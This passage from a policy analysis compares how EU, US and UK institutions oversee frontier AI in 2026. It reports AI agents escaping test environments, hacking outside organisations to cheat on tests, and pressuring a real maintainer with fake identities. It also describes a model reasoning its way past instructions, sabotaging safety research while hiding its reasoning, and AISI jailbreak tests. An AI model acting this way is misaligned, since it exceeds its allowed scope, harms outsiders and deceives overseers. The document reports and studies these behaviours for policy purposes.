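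The Commission has also tried to buy in expertise. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a tender worth €9.08 million for contractors to help monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. This is a limited form of delegation, in which contractors do some of the checking and the Commission still makes the decisions. Contracting can add specialists faster than civil service recruitment, but Stix's doubt that outside panels can replace expert staff applies to contractors too.

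Hiring more staff will not necessarily give the AI Office more capacity for each of its tasks. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 people to help centralise enforcement of the Act in Brussels and run a regulatory sandbox. If the Office's duties grow as fast as its staff, its safety unit will be no better equipped to evaluate a frontier model.

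### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, when it sent model developers letters titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the heavier duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the letters as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

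Virkkunen told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know from some of the most advanced developers:

- how they protect their models, through cybersecurity and physical security, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

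The choice of recipients shows how a small unit can manage with few staff. Virkkunen said that the safety questions did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them for months. The copyright letters went to companies whose failings were visible from outside, since anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. In both cases the developer has to do most of the work by assembling the evidence of its own compliance.

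The method is less good at finding out whether the answers are true. A company can describe its defences against theft accurately and in detail, but only a test would show whether they could stop a capable attacker. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

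Since then, the Office has mostly asked more questions. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An agent here is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and using websites. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had judged the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, and had sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The August requests covered the same subjects, so some of those reported in October may be the same ones. Nothing made public by early December pointed to a fine or an order to restrict a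 model.

Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so a slow start doesn't prove that the Office can't act. A better test will be whether it orders an evaluation under Article 92 when a developer's written answers leave serious doubts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some of those questions arose from an incident in July 2026, shortly before the enforcement powers began. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a closed environment when two of them, including its flagship Sol, got out. Stan reports that they reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then broke into the live systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reported that OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

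Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", according to 高. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but Benifei's point still holds because the Office depended on OpenAI for the information either way.

In the following weeks, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

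#### The gap in the law

The EU designed the AI Act as product legislation. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but is much harder to apply when an unreleased model leaves its test environment and damages somebody else's computers.

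Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The strongest measures in Article 93 also assume there is a product, so the Commission cannot recall a model that has not been sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, added that a company can answer an order by saying that it has shut the model down and is using a different one.

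The Commission reads the Act more broadly, and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. A good argument for that reading is that a duty to reduce risks before release would mean little if it began only at release. But a developer facing a fine of 3 percent of turnover would have a strong reason to contest the reading in court, and until a court decides, the Office has to plan its cases knowing that the reading could be rejected. The Hugging Face case may be easier, since Sol was OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the exemption for unreleased models gives the company less protection.

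The legislature could settle whether the Act covers a model in testing by stating that it does once the model affects outside systems. More engineers would not settle this question, but guidance from the Commission could reduce the uncertainty.

#### The gap in capacity

A less famous incident shows a different weakness. In May 2026, OpenAI agents interacted with RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also had not reported a case in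 which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

Part of the problem is again legal. Developers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI reported only the worst known case, and Euractiv infers from this that the company reads the duty fairly narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

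Whatever the right threshold is, somebody has to notice when a company stays below it without good reason. Outside researchers did so in the RubyGems case, four months after the event. To find such incidents itself, the AI Office would need people who can follow security reports, examine records of what agents did, and understand each developer's tests well enough to ask for the right records. The office is short of both expertise and staff, and a clearer definition would not change that. Enforcement of New York City's hiring law had the same weakness.

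The incidents brought some change. Early in September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. Later that month OpenAI disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. Public embarrassment probably contributed to OpenAI's response at least as much as fear of the AI Office, though the two are hard to separate.

### Is the Office short of powers or of people?

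In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Asked by a journalist for the Commission's view, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. This is nearly right about formal authority, apart from the dispute over models in testing, but it leaves open whether the Office has enough staff to use that authority.

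Benifei agrees with the Commission about the Office's legal powers but not about its resources. Benifei told Soares that the Office can already get access to models, run independent evaluations and restrict dangerous products, but that the Commission has to give it the political backing, money and technical expertise to act at once. Voss made a similar complaint about staffing well before the powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had also called enforcement slow and poorly resourced. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

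Benifei's mention of political backing points to a weakness that hiring cannot fix, which is that the AI Office is not an independent agency. Its officials work for commissioners who also handle trade and industrial policy, and who want an international agreement on AI safety that the United States opposes. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules despite this resistance. This structure leaves the Office open to pressure, but that does not show that anyone has applied it.

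The Office has a small staff, but it can draw on outside advice. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to systemic risks, and an alert can justify an evaluation under Article 92. The Office also has an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups. At the forum's second meeting, on 16 November, the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. These bodies can point the staff to the most urgent problems, but they cannot carry out the investigations.

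### The member states

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities are mainly responsible for "high-risk" AI systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in products such as medical devices. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name these authorities and make one of them the single contact point for the public and other governments.

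By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Some of the others may have done so since. The figure is only a rough guide to capacity, because a country with experienced product inspectors may have a parliament that is slow to pass the necessary law, while another may name an office on time but give it two employees. Still, naming an authority is the easiest step, and a state that has not taken it is unlikely to have trained the staff.

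National differences also matter because companies sell the same product across the EU. If one country checks hiring software carefully and its neighbour does not, the same system can face an investigation only in the first country.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its powers, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI built into products already covered by safety law by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

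When Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, the stated aim of the delay was to leave time for guidance and technical standards, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The standards turn broad legal requirements, such as suitable accuracy, into specific ones that a company can meet and an inspector can check.

The timing supports this explanation. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026, but its consultation on a draft was open until 23 June, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Companies would have had less than six weeks between the end of the consultation and the start of the rules. With most contact points also missing in March, few authorities could have applied the law if it had started on time. This is close to what Andrews, Pritchett and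 Woolcock mean by premature load bearing.

There is also clear evidence of worries about competitiveness. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* describes how negotiations between Parliament and the member states broke down at one point, mainly over how to treat machinery and medical devices. Negotiators who cared only about readiness would have had little reason to fight over which industries the Act should cover. The final text also extends the Act's support for innovation from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones. The Commission had prepared its proposal with a call for evidence, a "reality check" in which companies and others described their experience, and a panel of small businesses, according to the proposal in the register of the Council of the EU. Such exercises tend to collect complaints about the cost of compliance.

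The EU left the enforcement date for general-purpose models alone, but this doesn't settle whether it postponed the high-risk rules because it lacked the capacity to carry them out or because it wanted lighter regulation. A legislature that simply wanted lighter regulation could have postponed both, and the same amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. But both explanations predict the difference. Enforcement against general-purpose models needed one office in Brussels, which already existed, while the high-risk rules needed 27 national systems and a set of standards. The general-purpose rules also fall largely on American companies, while the high-risk rules affect European manufacturers of machines and medical equipment.

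Lack of capacity therefore best explains why the EU could not keep the original date, while concern about competitiveness explains more of the argument over who should be exempt. The two causes are connected, because governments that had treated high-risk supervision as urgent could have named their authorities and paid for them between 2024, when the Act became law, and 2026. If many member states still lack working authorities in late 2027, after sixteen extra months, too little preparation time will no longer be a convincing excuse.

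## The United States: voluntary testing and outside auditors

No US federal agency has the kind of powers over frontier models that the EU's AI Office has. The federal government tests models that developers choose to hand over. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. The binding rules come from the states, which mostly have less technical expertise than the federal government.

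### The federal testing centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, so it negotiated with them. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for any public account of the testing.

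The Trump administration kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an executive order to use the term "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. After that order, the centre took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

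Testing continued under the new administration. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and by June the centre had reportedly completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Forbes, attributes that figure to the centre's then director.

The centre has done this with little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

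The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Since then the head of NIST has run the centre as acting director.

The centre has also stopped issuing public reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told it to stop. By August, members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had meanwhile asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

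In the autumn, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees or a wish to please the technology industry could now alter or mute its findings. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

Both readings could be right, since a testing body can gain influence over policy while losing its freedom to publish. The reports stopped months before the new reporting line became public, so the administration could evidently silence the centre without that change. The new line does bring the testers closer to the president's advisers. A larger budget would be good evidence for the hopeful reading, but in November the centre still had its $10 million. Even if the White House reads every finding carefully,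 customers, courts and state regulators cannot use unpublished test results.

Congress could make the centre more durable by writing it into law. Without a statute, an administration can rename, redirect or close the centre when it likes. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

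### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026, Trump called off a planned executive order on AI safety, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Roll Call, 2026). His administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews of new models before dropping the idea (Roll Call, 2026). On 2 June he signed a voluntary version, Executive Order 14409. The law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) calls even this order a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted proposals it thought might impede AI.

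The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three main steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The decision rests on classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
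2. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order to build a licensing system, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could sign a different order.

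The order moved the main responsibility for federal testing away from NIST. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on frontier models, while the Commerce Department only has to be consulted, through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI. The move makes some sense for hacking, since the NSA knows far more about breaking into computers than a standards body does. But the tests in the order cover only hacking, so a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its own developer, could fall outside the process.

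The Congressional Research Service identifies several other ways the voluntary design could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. Trump also gave the agencies no new money. One of their tasks was to create a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in its 2027 budget.

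Outsiders have had little chance to find out whether any of this has happened. The framework was due by 1 August, and a week later Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process remained confidential. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy makes sense for the tests themselves, because a hacker could learn from them, but much less for a list of participating companies or a count of completed reviews.

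### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Soon afterwards he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

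The Accord set no dates, but the task force agreed some with the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
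- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the Accord.

The January standards are the companies' own rules rather than government standards, since the White House statement refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. That is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, though much narrower than safety in general.

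The Accord does better than most summit declarations on Floridi's four signs for telling a useful soft rule from an empty one. It assigns duties to named companies, and the December dates let observers check whether those companies have taken the early steps. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, so the Accord could become a step towards law. It does worst on monitoring. ABC News reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

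### Who could check the auditors

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start before the companies' own standards are due. Once those standards exist, an auditor may only have to check whether the company follows them. That check would still be useful, since a company can write an excellent safety policy and ignore it, but a company with weak standards could pass.

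The American record on company-commissioned audits is not encouraging, as the HireVue and Pymetrics audits of hiring software showed. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have picked. "Entirely" is too strong, because government bodies in Washington and London also test models, but it describes the Accord's audits well. The think tank proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them, and assign them to companies. Assigning them matters most, because auditors who don't need a company to pick them again have less reason to go easy on it.

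No existing body could easily take on the job:

- CAISSI has engineers who have tested the same companies' models, which would help them notice a shallow audit. But it has a tiny budget, no power to open an auditor's files, and apparently no permission to publish. If it spent half its budget on the task, at the assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, it would have about three people for each company.
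- The NSA has the technical skill to judge whether a model's hacking tests were any good. It has no experience of supervising auditors, though, and its culture of secrecy would make it hard for customers or investors to learn which audits were poor.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false public claim about an audit might give it a case. It would need to know that the claim was false, which takes the kind of expertise it would be trying to check.
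- The board committees can demand explanations from managers, but their members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

The PCAOB, which Guha and colleagues recommend as a model, solves these problems for financial audits with inspectors, published findings and the power to bar bad auditors. Aviation regulators also let manufacturers check some of their own work, but officials supervise them and can withdraw the permission. Some scholars go further and propose that the state license competing private regulators. All of these arrangements delegate checking to private parties under a public body, whereas the Accord so far has only a task force that meets the companies. Unless that changes, auditors may not be seriously tested until a company that has just passed its audit has an accident.

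### The states: binding laws, few engineers

State legislatures have been much more willing to pass binding laws. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Two of the newer laws deal directly with frontier models.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million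 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both states have built on existing institutions. New York's choice looks better, because its financial department already examines banks and insurers, and the new office can call on the department's lawyers and investigators. California's emergency planners know how to respond to a disaster but have no comparable history of questioning companies about their technical claims. In both states, the attorney general has to balance AI cases against all other work.

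The penalties are also small for companies of this size. In the earlier example of the deterrence formula, a company gained €120 million by skipping safety tests. A fine of $1 million would not deter it even if the state caught every breach. The laws therefore depend more on reputation, whistleblowers, and the embarrassment a company would face for breaking its own published safety framework.

California's experience shows how badly a binding disclosure rule can fail without the staff to carry it out. In 2023 its legislature told the state's technology department to make a comprehensive inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) reports that the department polled the agencies in two emails and then said that California had no such systems. Yet the state's unemployment office uses an algorithm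 to score how likely applications are to be fraudulent, and its health insurance exchange uses automated document processing to help determine who is eligible. Both tools affect whether people receive money or insurance, though some of the paper's other examples, such as a chatbot for students seeking financial aid, may not count as high-risk. The legislature's instruction was binding and its definition was broad, but the department had nobody who would recognise that a count of zero was implausible.

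#### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government may stop the states before their institutions mature. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override certain state laws. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act, a law on algorithmic discrimination that the state replaced in May 2026.

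Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws by the time Gaikwad and colleagues finished their study in the autumn, and the proposals they reviewed would leave states free to decide how their own agencies buy AI. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without binding replacements, American developers would face only the voluntary federal arrangements at home. Even the possibility of an override can weaken a state institution, since a legislature has less reason to fund an office that Congress may soon make redundant.

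#### What officials in North Carolina said

Gaikwad and colleagues studied how North Carolina decided what to do about its own use of AI. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council for 30 to 45 minutes each, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four after. They also examined 49 governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They used language models to help sort the documents by theme, but checked the results and made all judgements about legal force themselves.

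The study found that North Carolina's rules for keeping the state informed about its own AI took effect well before any that affected people could use. Agencies have to keep inventories of their AI systems, and an executive order of September 2025 told each cabinet agency to form an oversight team. Agencies also have to notify people whom their AI may affect, but the document that requires this notice states that it creates no enforceable right. The researchers found no AI-specific right in force to challenge or correct a decision by the state. Someone refused public assistance can still use the ordinary appeals process, but a person who doesn't know that AI played a part has little reason to raise it.

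Capacity came up repeatedly in the interviews. One member said the people who had to carry out the roadmap were overwhelmed, and that the council had paced some commitments because they "would require too much effort and human capacity". The same member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." Under the roadmap, the state would "realign its existing funding". Gaikwad and colleagues explain that an inventory fits into an existing office's routine, while a complaints process with authority needs new staff and legal standing.

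The other obstacle was a lack of legal authority. The governor can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can create a right to sue or give a regulator new powers. Two bills with enforcement provisions have sat in committee since 2025. One would require developers to report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Nine interviews with members of one advisory council are limited evidence, and people who helped write a cautious plan may find it easier to blame a staff shortage than a lack of will. The interviews also contain hints of politics, with one member describing industry as "begging for guardrails" and another warning of the "enormous influence" of the large model providers. The study is most useful for showing that limited capacity can shape a plan before anyone tries to carry it out, since council members trimmed some of the commitments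 to fit the available staff.

### Did weakness cause the voluntary strategy?

Weak institutions partly explain why the US federal government relies on voluntary testing. Biden's administration was more favourable to regulation, but its testing institute also depended on voluntary agreements because Congress had given it no power to require developers to hand over their models. A mandatory review of every frontier model and every major update would overwhelm a body with a budget of $10 million a year. Federal agencies also struggle with the AI duties they already have. A review cited by Gaikwad and colleagues could verify from public records that agencies had implemented only some of 45 federal AI requirements, fewer than 40 percent, although some agencies may have complied without publishing evidence.

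But weak institutions don't explain the main choices of 2026. Trump said he worried that the cancelled order could threaten the lead over China, and the order he did sign opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". If a shortage of testers had been the obstacle, the natural response would have been to hire more. Instead, the administration left the centre with a tiny budget by federal standards and told it to stop publishing reports it was already able to produce.

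The government has also shown that it can act when it wants to. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. This resembles the evidence from wartime taxation that Fukuyama uses to separate capacity from will. It shows that the government could compel a company to act, but not that it could run a licensing system, because one intervention against one company is much easier than supervising an industry. Biden had gone further in a different way in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report the results of their safety tests. That requirement needed few staff, and Trump revoked the order containing it on his first day back in office.

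The states rely less on voluntary methods for frontier models than Washington does, even though their institutions are thinner. This is evidence against the idea that thin institutions lead governments to choose voluntary methods. Capacity does seem to affect what kind of binding law the states choose. California and New York settled on disclosure and incident reports, which a small office can at least collect, and neither tried to license frontier models.

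So the choice to keep federal controls voluntary was mainly political, while weak institutions help to explain why the Accord relies on private auditors. By September 2026 the White House wanted some assurance about frontier models quickly, and it had no public inspectorate to examine them. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary, argues that rebuilding the government's expertise has to start now. The timing matters because the White House may yet make the Accord binding. If it does while CAISSI still has $10 million and no permanent director, federal officials will have the right to demand audit reports but hardly anyone able to judge their quality.

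## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise without statutory powers

The United Kingdom has almost the reverse of the EU's arrangement. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff who study the most capable AI models, but it has no legal power over the companies that make them. Ministers set it up in November 2023 without legislation (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Fifteen months later they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and narrowed its work towards national security, leaving out bias and discrimination.

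### Money, computing power and staff

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 AISI put its funding at £66 million a financial year. It also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

Most tests limit how much computing power an AI agent can use on a task, and AISI showed in 2026 that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. So a tester with too little computing power may conclude that a model can't do something it could do in a longer run.

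The team has roughly tripled in two years, from a little over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Many of the institute's leaders come from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

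This kind of recruitment carries a risk, since officials may go easy on former colleagues or on companies they hope to join. The institute's published results show little sign of that, and they include findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In April 2026 AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would continue sabotaging safety research once sabotage was under way. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning did not match what it showed the user, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier models.

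### Testing, research and advice

Some of the institute's tests try to get round a model's safeguards. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter describes watching four of the institute's experts try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax as a weapon. They asked in various ways and, when the chatbot refused, used a custom algorithm. Other tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, such as how far it gets in a simulated cyberattack. A third group of tests examines alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within its set limits.

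The institute tests some models before release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a year later the UK institute reported tests on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It needs no arrangement with the developer to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

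The institute also gives away much of its testing software, so other governments and researchers can run similar tests. It and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research, and the first round funded 60 projects.

The institute's influence on ministers is harder to judge, because private advice leaves little public record. AISI's job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* mentions "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office, and Leung's second job is plainly one of them. The institute has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI.

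### What companies grant and what they can refuse

Rost writes that the institute cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. It also cannot impose fines. If it discovered a week before a launch that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it could warn the developer, tell ministers and publish the result. The developer could still launch the model on schedule.

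Companies have nevertheless given AISI considerable access. According to AISI's record of its work up to October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic collaborate with it on model security, Google DeepMind signed a research agreement in December 2025, and Microsoft became a partner in May 2026. The institute has also tested frontier AI companies' internal monitors by attacking them. This is deeper access than many regulators have to the firms they supervise.

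A list of the institute's partnerships doesn't show which companies refused. Rost notes that if a company declines to hand over a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute's record includes no similar partnership with Meta or xAI. Either company may have refused or may be cooperating privately, or the institute may not have asked.

There is less evidence on whether companies act on the findings. The institute says that its access helps it support companies' "safety-related decisions", but this doesn't show which recommendations they accepted. The EU's AI Office has asked some leading developers about this and can require them to answer, though it has far fewer people than the institute who could judge their answers.

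### The July 2026 test

In late July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Each model worked as an agent on a cyber range, a simulated network, where it had to find a protected piece of data. The institute wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it left internet access open to let the agents download tools and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

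In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the range and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found that no harm resulted, but admitted that several of the actions had come close to causing it.

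The first of these actions took place on 25 July. The institute had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and its general security system did not detect data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from until 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour, and the institute published its account a week later.

#### What the replay found

The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked someone it described as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach the internet. An agent on a long task regularly condenses its history into a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real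 person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

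Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers write such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This supports their interpretation, though they acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's own account of its reasoning and lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

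To find out how common the behaviour was, they also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
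| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

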